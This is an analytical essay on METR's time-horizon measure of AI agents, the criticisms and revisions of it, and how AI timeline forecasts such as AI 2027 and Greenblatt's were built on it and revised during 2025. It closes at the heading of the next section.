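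A hypothetical agent completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The odds fall sixteenfold as the length rises sixteenfold, so β is 1. They reach 1 to 1 at four times half an hour, so the 50% horizon, h, is two hours. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 80% that is 120 minutes × 1/4, or 30 minutes, and at 90% it is about 13 minutes. If β were 0.5 and the 50% horizon were still two hours, the 80% horizon would be only 7.5 minutes.

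The two hours are how long the task would take a person. The agent usually finishes much sooner, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can work unattended for two hours.

### About eleven doublings in six years

GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019. GPT-4 reached about five minutes in 2023, o1 reached 39 minutes in late 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 59 minutes in February 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. In their revised paper, which adds o3, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or just under seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

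To see what had improved, the team read transcripts of failed attempts. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 had repeated an action that had already failed, much as AutoGPT used to. The same was true of 2 of 32 failures by o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early, although the tasks it failed were harder than the ones GPT-4 failed.

Kwa and colleagues extended the line to tasks that take a month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often start to become useful around then. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the arithmetic is:

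- 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, which is 170 times 59 minutes.
- Multiplying by 170 takes 7.4 doublings.
- At 207 days each, these take 4.2 years, which leads to spring 2029.

The team's central estimate from the fitted line was that agents would first complete month-long tasks in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. That interval assumes the trend continues and does not reflect doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which the team considered the larger source of uncertainty. If progress instead followed the faster trend of 2024 and early 2025, agents would probably reach that length in 2027.

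The forecast for month-long tasks depends much more on the doubling time than on the exact horizon of any model. If every horizon were half as long as METR estimated, agents would complete month-long tasks one doubling, or seven months, later. If the doubling time were twice as long, they would do so more than four years later.

The measure gave forecasters an alternative to parameter counts and training compute, which they could no longer rely on. METR only needs to run a model to measure its time horizon. Ordinary benchmarks also become too easy within a few years, so it is hard to use them to track a long trend. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts GPT-2 and Claude on the same scale, and the result is easier to relate to a job than a loss or an exam score. Cotra, who once based her forecasts on the brain's computing power and now works at METR, calls time horizons the most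 useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. Forecasters soon began extrapolating the trend to AI systems that could replace programmers.

### The January 2026 revision

By the end of 2025, the best models succeeded at most of the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, which made little difference, and retested 14 models.

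| Model | Release | Horizon on old tasks | Horizon on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Estimated horizons got shorter for early models and longer for recent ones, so the trend became steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which means horizons grew about sevenfold a year instead of between four and five times. At that rate, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, horizons would reach a month in the autumn of 2027, a year and a half earlier than under the original trend.

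Some of this speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. Both columns of the table cover the same models, and METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The 95% intervals for the two doubling times, 129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days, overlap considerably. For the whole period since 2019 the doubling time stayed at 196 days, but METR had not retested any model from before 2023.

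A more serious weakness of the revision is that METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest, so the time horizons of the best models depended heavily on those estimates. METR later warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable when measured with these tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

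### Tidy tasks and real work

Kwa and colleagues list several ways their tasks are easier than real jobs. Only the agent changes the environment, no other people or agents are involved, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so artificial that forecasters can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

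METR had tried to test how much this matters by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or a limited supply of something the agent needs. Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for the task's length. But agents improved just as quickly on messy tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, the success rate on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier half and the tidier half.

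Witkin replies that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. In the revised paper, success on messy tasks of under an hour rose by more than 30 points, so that ceiling can't apply to them. METR's check is also limited, because the average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, while the team guessed that writing a good research paper would score at least 9. The similar trends are therefore good evidence about slightly messy programming, but weak evidence about work as messy as research.

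In another test, METR used real problems from its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained the code. One bug took an employee 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the employees', and a one-hour horizon would shrink to 3 to 12 minutes if measured by employees' times. If that ratio stayed the same, agents would be able to do tasks that take an experienced employee a month, but 16 to 28 months later than the trend suggests. METR accepts this and compares its time horizons to what a new hire or a freelancer could do.

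Automatic scoring also overstates what the agents can do. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), staff reviewed code that agents had written for 18 real tasks in two large open-source projects and judged whether the projects could accept it without substantial extra work. The agents often got the main function right but left out tests or documentation, or wrote poor-quality code.

Horizons also vary between fields. In a note for METR (2026), Kwa writes that they are about as long for mathematics as for software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, which is better evidence for applying the trend outside programming than for applying any particular horizon length. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) later compared the trend with much shorter horizons for real work inside OpenAI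 and Google.

### How well METR timed people

Witkin's other main criticism concerns the times METR recorded for humans. METR recruited mostly through its employees' professional contacts, and Witkin calculates that it had only about three successful attempts per task. It also paid people $50 to $100 an hour, which rewards slow work, and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task. If people took too long, METR's estimate of every agent's time horizon is too long as well.

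METR did not comment on Witkin's article before it appeared, but its papers address much of this. One bias in the data works in the opposite direction. METR estimates a task's length from successful attempts only, so a person who gives up after six hours does not affect the estimate. Kwa and colleagues think this makes long tasks look shorter, and agents weaker, than they are.

Their main defence is that the trend can hold even if the estimates of human time are wrong. If every estimate were three times too long, the doubling time would be the same. Witkin answers that the errors are probably uneven. An expert can't do a two-second task much faster than anyone else, but might finish an "eight-hour" task in two hours.

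If the time estimates are right for short tasks but three times too long for long ones, GPT-2's horizon stays at two seconds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's falls from an hour to 20 minutes. The doubling time over those six years rises only from 6.7 months to 7.8, because a threefold error is small compared with an 1,800-fold increase. Over the shorter period between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the same error would raise the doubling time more, from 5.0 months to 6.6. Uneven errors therefore have little effect on the long trend but could account for much of the apparent acceleration since 2023. Kwa passes on a similar warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, about the long tasks that nobody has timed.

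An outside reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), mostly supports METR's trend. It allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, including those METR's staff had estimated, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves were less certain. Counting failed human attempts lengthened them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change if METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, but the analysis could not test whether it had.

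### The shortage of long tasks

During 2025 the leading models' horizons rose from about one hour to more than four. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original set had only 14 tasks in that range, many of them cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises. A company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, and might do so by accident, since AI companies work on those skills anyway.

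A few tasks can greatly affect a model's estimated time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but none of the roughly six lasting two to four hours. Because METR fits a smooth curve to these results, the failures on longer tasks lowered the model's estimated horizon to 59 minutes, even though it usually succeeded on slightly longer tasks.

Kwa agrees that the shortage of tasks is one of the measure's main problems, and says readers should take the error bars seriously. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa doesn't know whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because an unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon, but forecasters can learn very little from a 10% or 20% lead over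 the previous best model.

Some models may also have seen the answers. Witkin estimates that nearly two-thirds of the HCAST tasks in the original set carried some risk of this because the task or its solution was public. METR checked the 2026 set by removing every task with a public solution. Most horizons changed by no more than 10%, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model, fell by 40%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's advantage on the public tasks came from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR suspects the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can change the result.

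### Whether the curve produces the exponential

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the exponential trend follows "almost tautologically" from the logistic curve. It recovers much the same trend using only each model's overall success percentage, not which tasks the model solved, and assuming the same slope (β) for every model.

A METR employee replied in the comments that the choice of curve had not produced the exponential trend, and fitted a deliberately crude alternative that also gave exponential growth. The employee said the trend arises because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with roughly as many taking one to two minutes as one to two hours, and because the percentage that models solve has risen by about the same amount each year.

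In a simplified case, tasks range from one second to 16 hours, which is about 16 doublings, and are spread evenly across those doublings. If a model solves every task shorter than its horizon and none of the longer ones, each doubling of the horizon adds about 6 percentage points to its score. Steady gains in the score then correspond to exponential growth in the horizon.

The criticism is partly right, because METR chose the spread of task lengths and the same progress looks much less dramatic as a score. One commenter gives overall scores of 66% for o3 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about three times as long. But the choice of tasks did not guarantee that scores would rise steadily. If they had stalled, the exponential growth in horizons would have stopped. The task lengths also reflect real differences in how long people take, so a model that gains 6 points along this trend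 has moved on to tasks twice as long.

The units can mislead readers into thinking that twice the horizon means twice the usefulness. A METR researcher guessed in the same discussion that doubling the horizon might speed up work on much longer tasks by a factor of only about 1.2. People would step in half as often, but would have more code to understand and more complicated mistakes to fix each time.

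### How modelling choices change the result

The choice of curve does affect individual horizons, especially for the best models, because few of the tasks are too hard for them, which leaves the curve poorly constrained. In March 2026, METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. Reasonable alternatives shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and lengthened their 80% horizons by up to a factor of two. Noise in the human completion times might have inflated the best models' 50% horizons by a further 30% or so, though METR was very unsure of that figure.

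The main cause is that a logistic curve gives failure on very easy tasks almost no probability, so when a strong model fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes flatter. This lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks of under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. METR had also mistakenly used a setting that flattened the curves further. Correcting it in March 2026 shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

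These changes are mostly smaller than METR's published error bars, and they shift a forecast by less than one doubling. The shape of the trend affects forecasts more. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted several growth curves to the revised data and found that they explained the past about equally well. The average date for reaching a one-month horizon was September 2028 with steady exponential growth and November 2027 with accelerating growth. For tasks of 125 years, the average dates were 2032 and 2029.

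Kwa answered that the data back to 2019 fit steady or slightly accelerating growth best. There is also a theoretical reason to expect acceleration eventually, because an AI that could do everything people do would have no limit on task length, and steady exponential growth never reaches infinity. But nobody can tell from the data when the acceleration would begin.

The same reanalysis claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because METR ignored how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. METR's staff replied that the hard tasks are already in the data and flatten the fitted curve. A METR statistician's own model, which separated timed tasks from estimated ones, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as the published figures. Competent analysts' estimates therefore differ by a factor of about twenty, which makes an 80% horizon a poor basis for a precise date.

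### What 50% success means

METR uses a 50% success rate because it is the easiest level to estimate, but few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. In the original paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 15 minutes. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days, so on the original trend they reach any given length 14 to 18 months after the 50% horizons do.

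A model with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks is usually much more reliable on some of them than on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks it consistently completed could rely on it for those.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that a fixed 50% bar is too strict, because people also succeed less often on longer tasks. It proposes comparing the AI with people's actual success rate at each length. When METR scored its human workers the way it scores AI models, their 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half, shorter than o3's. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low, because the pay scheme encouraged people to abandon a difficult task and start another. The proposed comparison is hard to make without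 a fair human success rate.

### Ord's half-life and higher reliability

The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time, however far it has got. The 50% horizon h is then a half-life, as with a radioactive atom:

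p = 0.5^(t / h)

An agent with a 50% chance of getting through one day's work therefore has only a 25% chance of getting through two.

Ord's formula also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, agents reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about one year after they reach 50%, and 99% about four years after they reach 50%. With the 131-day doubling time, the gap between 50% and 99% falls to a little over two years.

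In February 2026 Ord concluded that the rate is probably not constant. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the evidence is a more flexible formula, p = 0.5^((t / h)^k), in which a k below 1 means that the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Every model tested had a k below 1, typically about 0.6. Here is what each formula gives for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours:

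| | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, β = 1 | Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 1.7 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 30 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Success on an eight-hour task | 6% | 20% | 20% |

METR's data fit the last two about equally well, though the two give very different estimates for 99% reliability. With a falling failure rate, the 99% horizon is more than a thousand times shorter than the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon would take nearly six years to reach the current length of the 50% horizon at the original doubling time, and between three and four years at a doubling time of 131 days.

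People had a k of about 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly on long tasks. A person with the same two-hour horizon would complete a 24-hour task about 18% of the time, compared with 5% for the agent. This may be because people are better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes. But Ord had pointed out in 2025 that a mix of stronger and weaker people would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant failure rate, as would a mix of easier and harder tasks.

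GPT-5 fails some tasks on every attempt, which would seldom happen if its failures were random slips. This suggests that differences between tasks are a large part of why agents fail long tasks more often. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an account that fits this pattern better. It treats each attempt like a chess game, with the task's length as the opponent's rating. Under this account, an agent fails long tasks because they are harder, even if it makes no more mistakes per minute.

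METR can't yet reliably measure a 99% horizon, the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score 98% and appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

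## April to December 2025: forecasts built on the agent trend, and a turn to later dates

Within weeks of METR's publication, forecasters had extended its trend to predict when AI would fully automate coding. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which an AI company automates its coding in March 2027. The AI then speeds up the company's research so much that AI far exceeds human ability within about a year.

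A separate forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), supported the dates by estimating when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a harder target than the Automated Coder. To meet the definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

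### From a 15-minute horizon to a date

The simpler of their two models starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. The horizon then doubles in 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's seven-month doubling time since 2019 and the faster rates since 2024.

Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six weeks, and Eli Lifland thought ten years. Lifland guessed that six months would be enough on a company's actual projects, then raised the requirement because METR's tasks are easier than real work.

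They also disagreed slightly about the shape of the trend. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that doublings would get slower. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the last, n doublings take:

T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

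A working year is 2,000 hours, so a ten-year horizon is 80,000 times longer than 15 minutes, or 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, these take 73 months. With d = 0.9 they take 37. Here are the resulting dates, counted from March 2025:

| Horizon needed | First doubling | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 4.5 months | December 2028 | August 2027 |
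| Ten years | 4.5 months | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Ten years | 7 months | September 2034 | December 2029 |

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles faster each time, the forecast date for a superhuman coder barely depends on whether it must handle tasks that take a person six weeks or ten years, because the later doublings take so little time. With a constant doubling time, that choice moves the date by more than two years.

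Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than the public does. The last adjustment, which was much larger, was for AI speeding up algorithmic progress. They assumed AI tools already made this progress about 10% faster, and a superhuman coder would make it 5.5 times (Jurkovic) or 8.5 times (Lifland) as fast. The speed-up grows as AI gets closer to that level, so each improvement brings the next one sooner. They applied it only to algorithms, which they counted as half of AI progress, and not to the growth of computing power.

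With this feedback and Lifland's central settings, the AI Futures Project reports a date of January 2027 if doubling times shrink and September 2028 if they stay constant. The assumed speed-up moved the date forward by about a year and a half in the first case and almost three years in the second. METR had not measured the speed-up or the shrinking of doubling times.

### The gap between benchmarks and real work

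Lifland put more weight on the second model, which replaces the single allowance for real work with a list. It begins when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, which the authors expected around 2026. It then adds the time needed to acquire each missing ability, in months of progress at the pace of 2024. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave their own estimates:

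| Ability still missing | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks at 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| Codebases of 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Superhuman speed and low cost | 7 | 6 | 14 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 15 |

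These central estimates add up to roughly 43, 33 and 75 months, before any speed-up from AI research. The forecasters disagree most about work without tests, and so about whether skills learned on verifiable tasks carry over to other work. Lifland expected them to carry over fairly well, but noted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him while its practical effects had been smaller than he expected. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's forecasters add that even on a single project, a team of agents has a lot to work out, including who does which part and how to combine the results.

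### The scenario's year and its authors' medians

Everyone who published an overall forecast with *AI 2027* had a median later than the scenario's date of March 2027. Jurkovic's median for the superhuman coder was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and FutureSearch's was 2033. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, had a median of 2028.

The team wrote the scenario around the most likely year, which was 2027 in Lifland's version of the second model, although that model's median was December 2028. The team also chose 2027 because it matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 before publication, but by then, according to a comment from the team in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, it was too late to rewrite everything.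 A footnote on the scenario's front page said that the authors' medians were somewhat later.

### titotal's critique and what the authors changed

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the code and reasoning behind the AI 2027 timelines model. The forecasters replied briefly at once and at length in December, in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

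One objection was that the shrinking doubling times make the horizon infinite by a fixed date. As n grows, the formula above approaches T / (1 − d), which is 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, even before counting any speed-up from AI research, whether it starts at 15 nanoseconds or 15 minutes.

Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI is. That removes the absurdity, but the date still depends heavily on d, which nobody can measure well. Lifland later preferred a d of 0.92 to 0.9, and this change alone moves the infinite horizon from 45 months away to 56.

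titotal also saw little reason to expect shrinking doubling times at all. The faster progress since 2024 could be a one-off gain or a new constant rate. The authors agreed that the recent data were weak evidence and relied on a theoretical argument instead. A two-year project takes much the same skills as a one-year project, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do one should soon manage the other. Doubling from one minute to two depends more on specialised knowledge, which has to be learned piece by piece. titotal thought the opposite was likely for language models, since they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. No agent in 2025 came near tasks of that length, so neither side could test its view. After thinking about it further, the authors decided that they should have given shrinking doubling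 times more than 45%.

The most damaging test ran the model backwards. The code implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times its normal speed, as if AI tools had slowed researchers down, while Jurkovic estimated that the tools had sped research up by 3% to 30%. This happened because of a programming error. Lifland had meant algorithmic progress at the halfway point to a superhuman coder to be 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Fixing the error pushed the median forecast later by nine months.

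titotal had also noticed that neither model had produced the graph the team used to publicise the forecast. The authors apologised, and later found that an error had made its curve too steep for 2025.

Another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted a larger correction. The original model assumed that if AI doubled researchers' output, progress would stay twice as fast forever. But the easiest discoveries come first, so the same extra effort achieves less over time. Correcting this pushed the simpler model's median back by 13 months. All the corrections together moved it from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

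titotal's main complaint was that people were making life decisions based on such a model. The authors replied that some decisions, such as whether to spend years at law school, depend on a view about timing anyway, and that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. That is reasonable, but two outside readers had found enough mistakes to move the median by more than two years, so the original date deserved little trust. Lifland had partly anticipated this. His overall median of 2030 was later than either model's because he expected them to contain errors, and the corrected models came out close to it.

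### GPT-5 and Greenblatt's revision

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdko (2025) called the 25-minute figure strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose graph showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025.

That was the graph with the error. The forecasting model's central settings, a horizon of 15 minutes in February and a first doubling of 4.5 months, imply about 35 minutes by August, so GPT-5 fell short by much less than the graph showed. GPT-5's 50% horizon was ahead of METR's long-term trend. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) said that progress might recently have been faster than that trend. In November METR described OpenAI's next coding model as on trend, with a horizon of 162 minutes, though the true figure could have been anywhere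 from 75 to 350 minutes.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) why these results still made him expect full automation later. At the start of 2025 he had thought it plausible that companies would make very rapid gains by scaling up reinforcement learning, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. He calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer period. He suspected that much of the speed-up was a single jump with o3, and expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

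His forecast was for AI that could do all of AI research and development without people. It had three steps:

- An 80% horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, is 400 times GPT-5's 25 minutes. That takes 8.6 doublings, or four years at 170 days each, which leads to the second half of 2029.
- AI that can complete such benchmark tasks still can't do everything a research engineer does. Greenblatt's median for closing this gap was about two years.
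- Automating the rest of AI research would take roughly another 3 to 18 months.

Together these give a date of around 2032. For the horizon to reach one month by the start of 2028, it would have to double every 96 days on average, and he gave that a 25% chance.

| Full automation of AI research | Forecast in January 2025 | Forecast in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| From 2029 to the end of 2032 | 25% | 30% |
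| Later or never | 50% | 55% |

Greenblatt mostly became less confident in a very early date, and his median moved only slightly past the start of 2033. He also saw an argument for an earlier date, since another year of fast progress made it safer to extend the trend. He gave this less weight than the fact that progress had not followed the very fast path.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

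These forecasts all expect AI to speed up AI research, a little at first and then a lot. Until July 2025, the evidence for the small initial speedup was mostly what programmers said about their own work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested for it in a randomised trial for METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

They recruited 16 open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in mature projects where they had an average of five years' experience. After the developers described each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

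The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The trial undermined the usual evidence for a speed-up. If experienced programmers can misjudge the effect by 39 percentage points, a survey of engineers at AI companies can't establish how much AI is speeding up their research. The trial did not show that AI slows down programmers in general, because experts working on code they know well have the least to gain from help. METR had already found that its own employees fixed METR's software many times faster than outside contractors did. Lifland cited the trial's result as one reason for moving his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 that July.

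METR began a second trial with newer AI tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour (the first trial had paid $150), and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they could not say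 how long a task had taken.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that recent models materially speed up developers, though the trial can't show by how much. The 19% slowdown was therefore a sound measurement of early-2025 tools, but it was out of date within about a year. It gave forecasters good reason to assume a smaller speed-up at the start of a forecast, but little reason to assume it would stay small.

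### The AI Futures Model

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its two earlier models with one that divides the future into three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The model extends METR's trend to the time horizon such a system would need. Kokotajlo's central estimate of that horizon was three years at 80% reliability. The horizon grows more slowly if companies can't keep adding chips and staff at the same rate, and faster as AI takes over more of the coding. Each doubling can also be easier than the last, as in the earlier model.

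The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but someone still has to choose good ones and learn from the results, a skill the team calls research taste. How long this stage lasts depends on how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated, how fast it improves, and how much a shortage of chips for experiments slows the work.

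In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers until it reaches superintelligence. AI with better taste builds better AI, which in turn has better taste, but new ideas also become harder to find. With Lifland's central settings, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the gains from taste, so if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, and progress can keep accelerating. Progress can be fast even in the other simulations because the supply of chips also keeps growing.

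Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was 2032. Kokotajlo's date still depended on the assumption that titotal had criticized. With his other settings unchanged, a constant doubling time moved the date to 2034, or to 2030 if the doubling time stayed at its recent length of about four months.

For the superhuman coder, which the two generations of models have in common, Lifland's central settings now gave December 2031 instead of January 2027. The AI Futures Project divided up the five years as follows:

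| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can automate coding | 2 years later |
| Companies add computing power and staff more slowly | 1 year later |
| Experiments need chips as well as researchers | 1 year later |
| New estimates for other settings | 1 year later |

Only about 0.6 years of this change, part of the last row, came from measuring disappointingly slow growth in 80% horizons during 2025. Most of the rest came from thinking harder about how research works.

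Kokotajlo felt that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, but mostly deferred to the model. He expected progress to slow within a year or two, once companies could no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly. He would have preferred to extrapolate the trend in how much AI speeds up coding, but no one had measured that speedup every six months.

### Who moved, and whether the results justified it

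The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, with AGI here meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work.

| Date of change | Forecaster | Change in median | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2027 to 2028 | The list of gaps between benchmarks and real work |
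| April 2025 | Lifland | 2032 to 2031 | Early dates from the *AI 2027* models |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to those models, and METR's trial |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 to end of 2029 | Broad agreement with Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2033 to 2035 | First results from the new model |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 to 2030 | Events moving more slowly than in the scenario |

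Some newspapers made the change look larger by comparing the scenario's date of 2027, which was a most likely year, with the new model's median. They also attributed Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo because the project's website displayed those settings by default.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares about fifteen forecasts, mostly by named individuals who had published at least two dates for roughly the same milestone. During 2025 the Metaculus median also moved later, as did the dates of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd's date moved earlier. The forecasts' definitions of the milestone don't match exactly, and not all of the changes were independent, since Kokotajlo's August revision followed a conversation with Greenblatt.

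Results on or slightly above trend justified a later date only for people who had expected faster progress. Greenblatt was one of them, and he was right to lower his probability that advanced AI would arrive in the next few years. Someone who had simply extended METR's seven-month doubling time should have moved their forecast earlier after GPT-5. Kokotajlo and Lifland had a separate reason to change their forecasts: their old models contained mistakes that needed correcting regardless of GPT-5's performance.

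GPT-5 was also a poor test of how fast AI could progress, because its training run was relatively small. One of Greenblatt's readers suggested that OpenAI had designed it to be cheap to run.

Three months later, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon about twice as long as GPT-5's on METR's original tasks. This did not affect the settings of the December model, which used only 80% horizons. In April 2026, after more such results, the AI Futures Project moved both men's medians for the Automated Coder earlier by about a year and a half.

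## January to August 2026: agents run for hours and forecasts shorten

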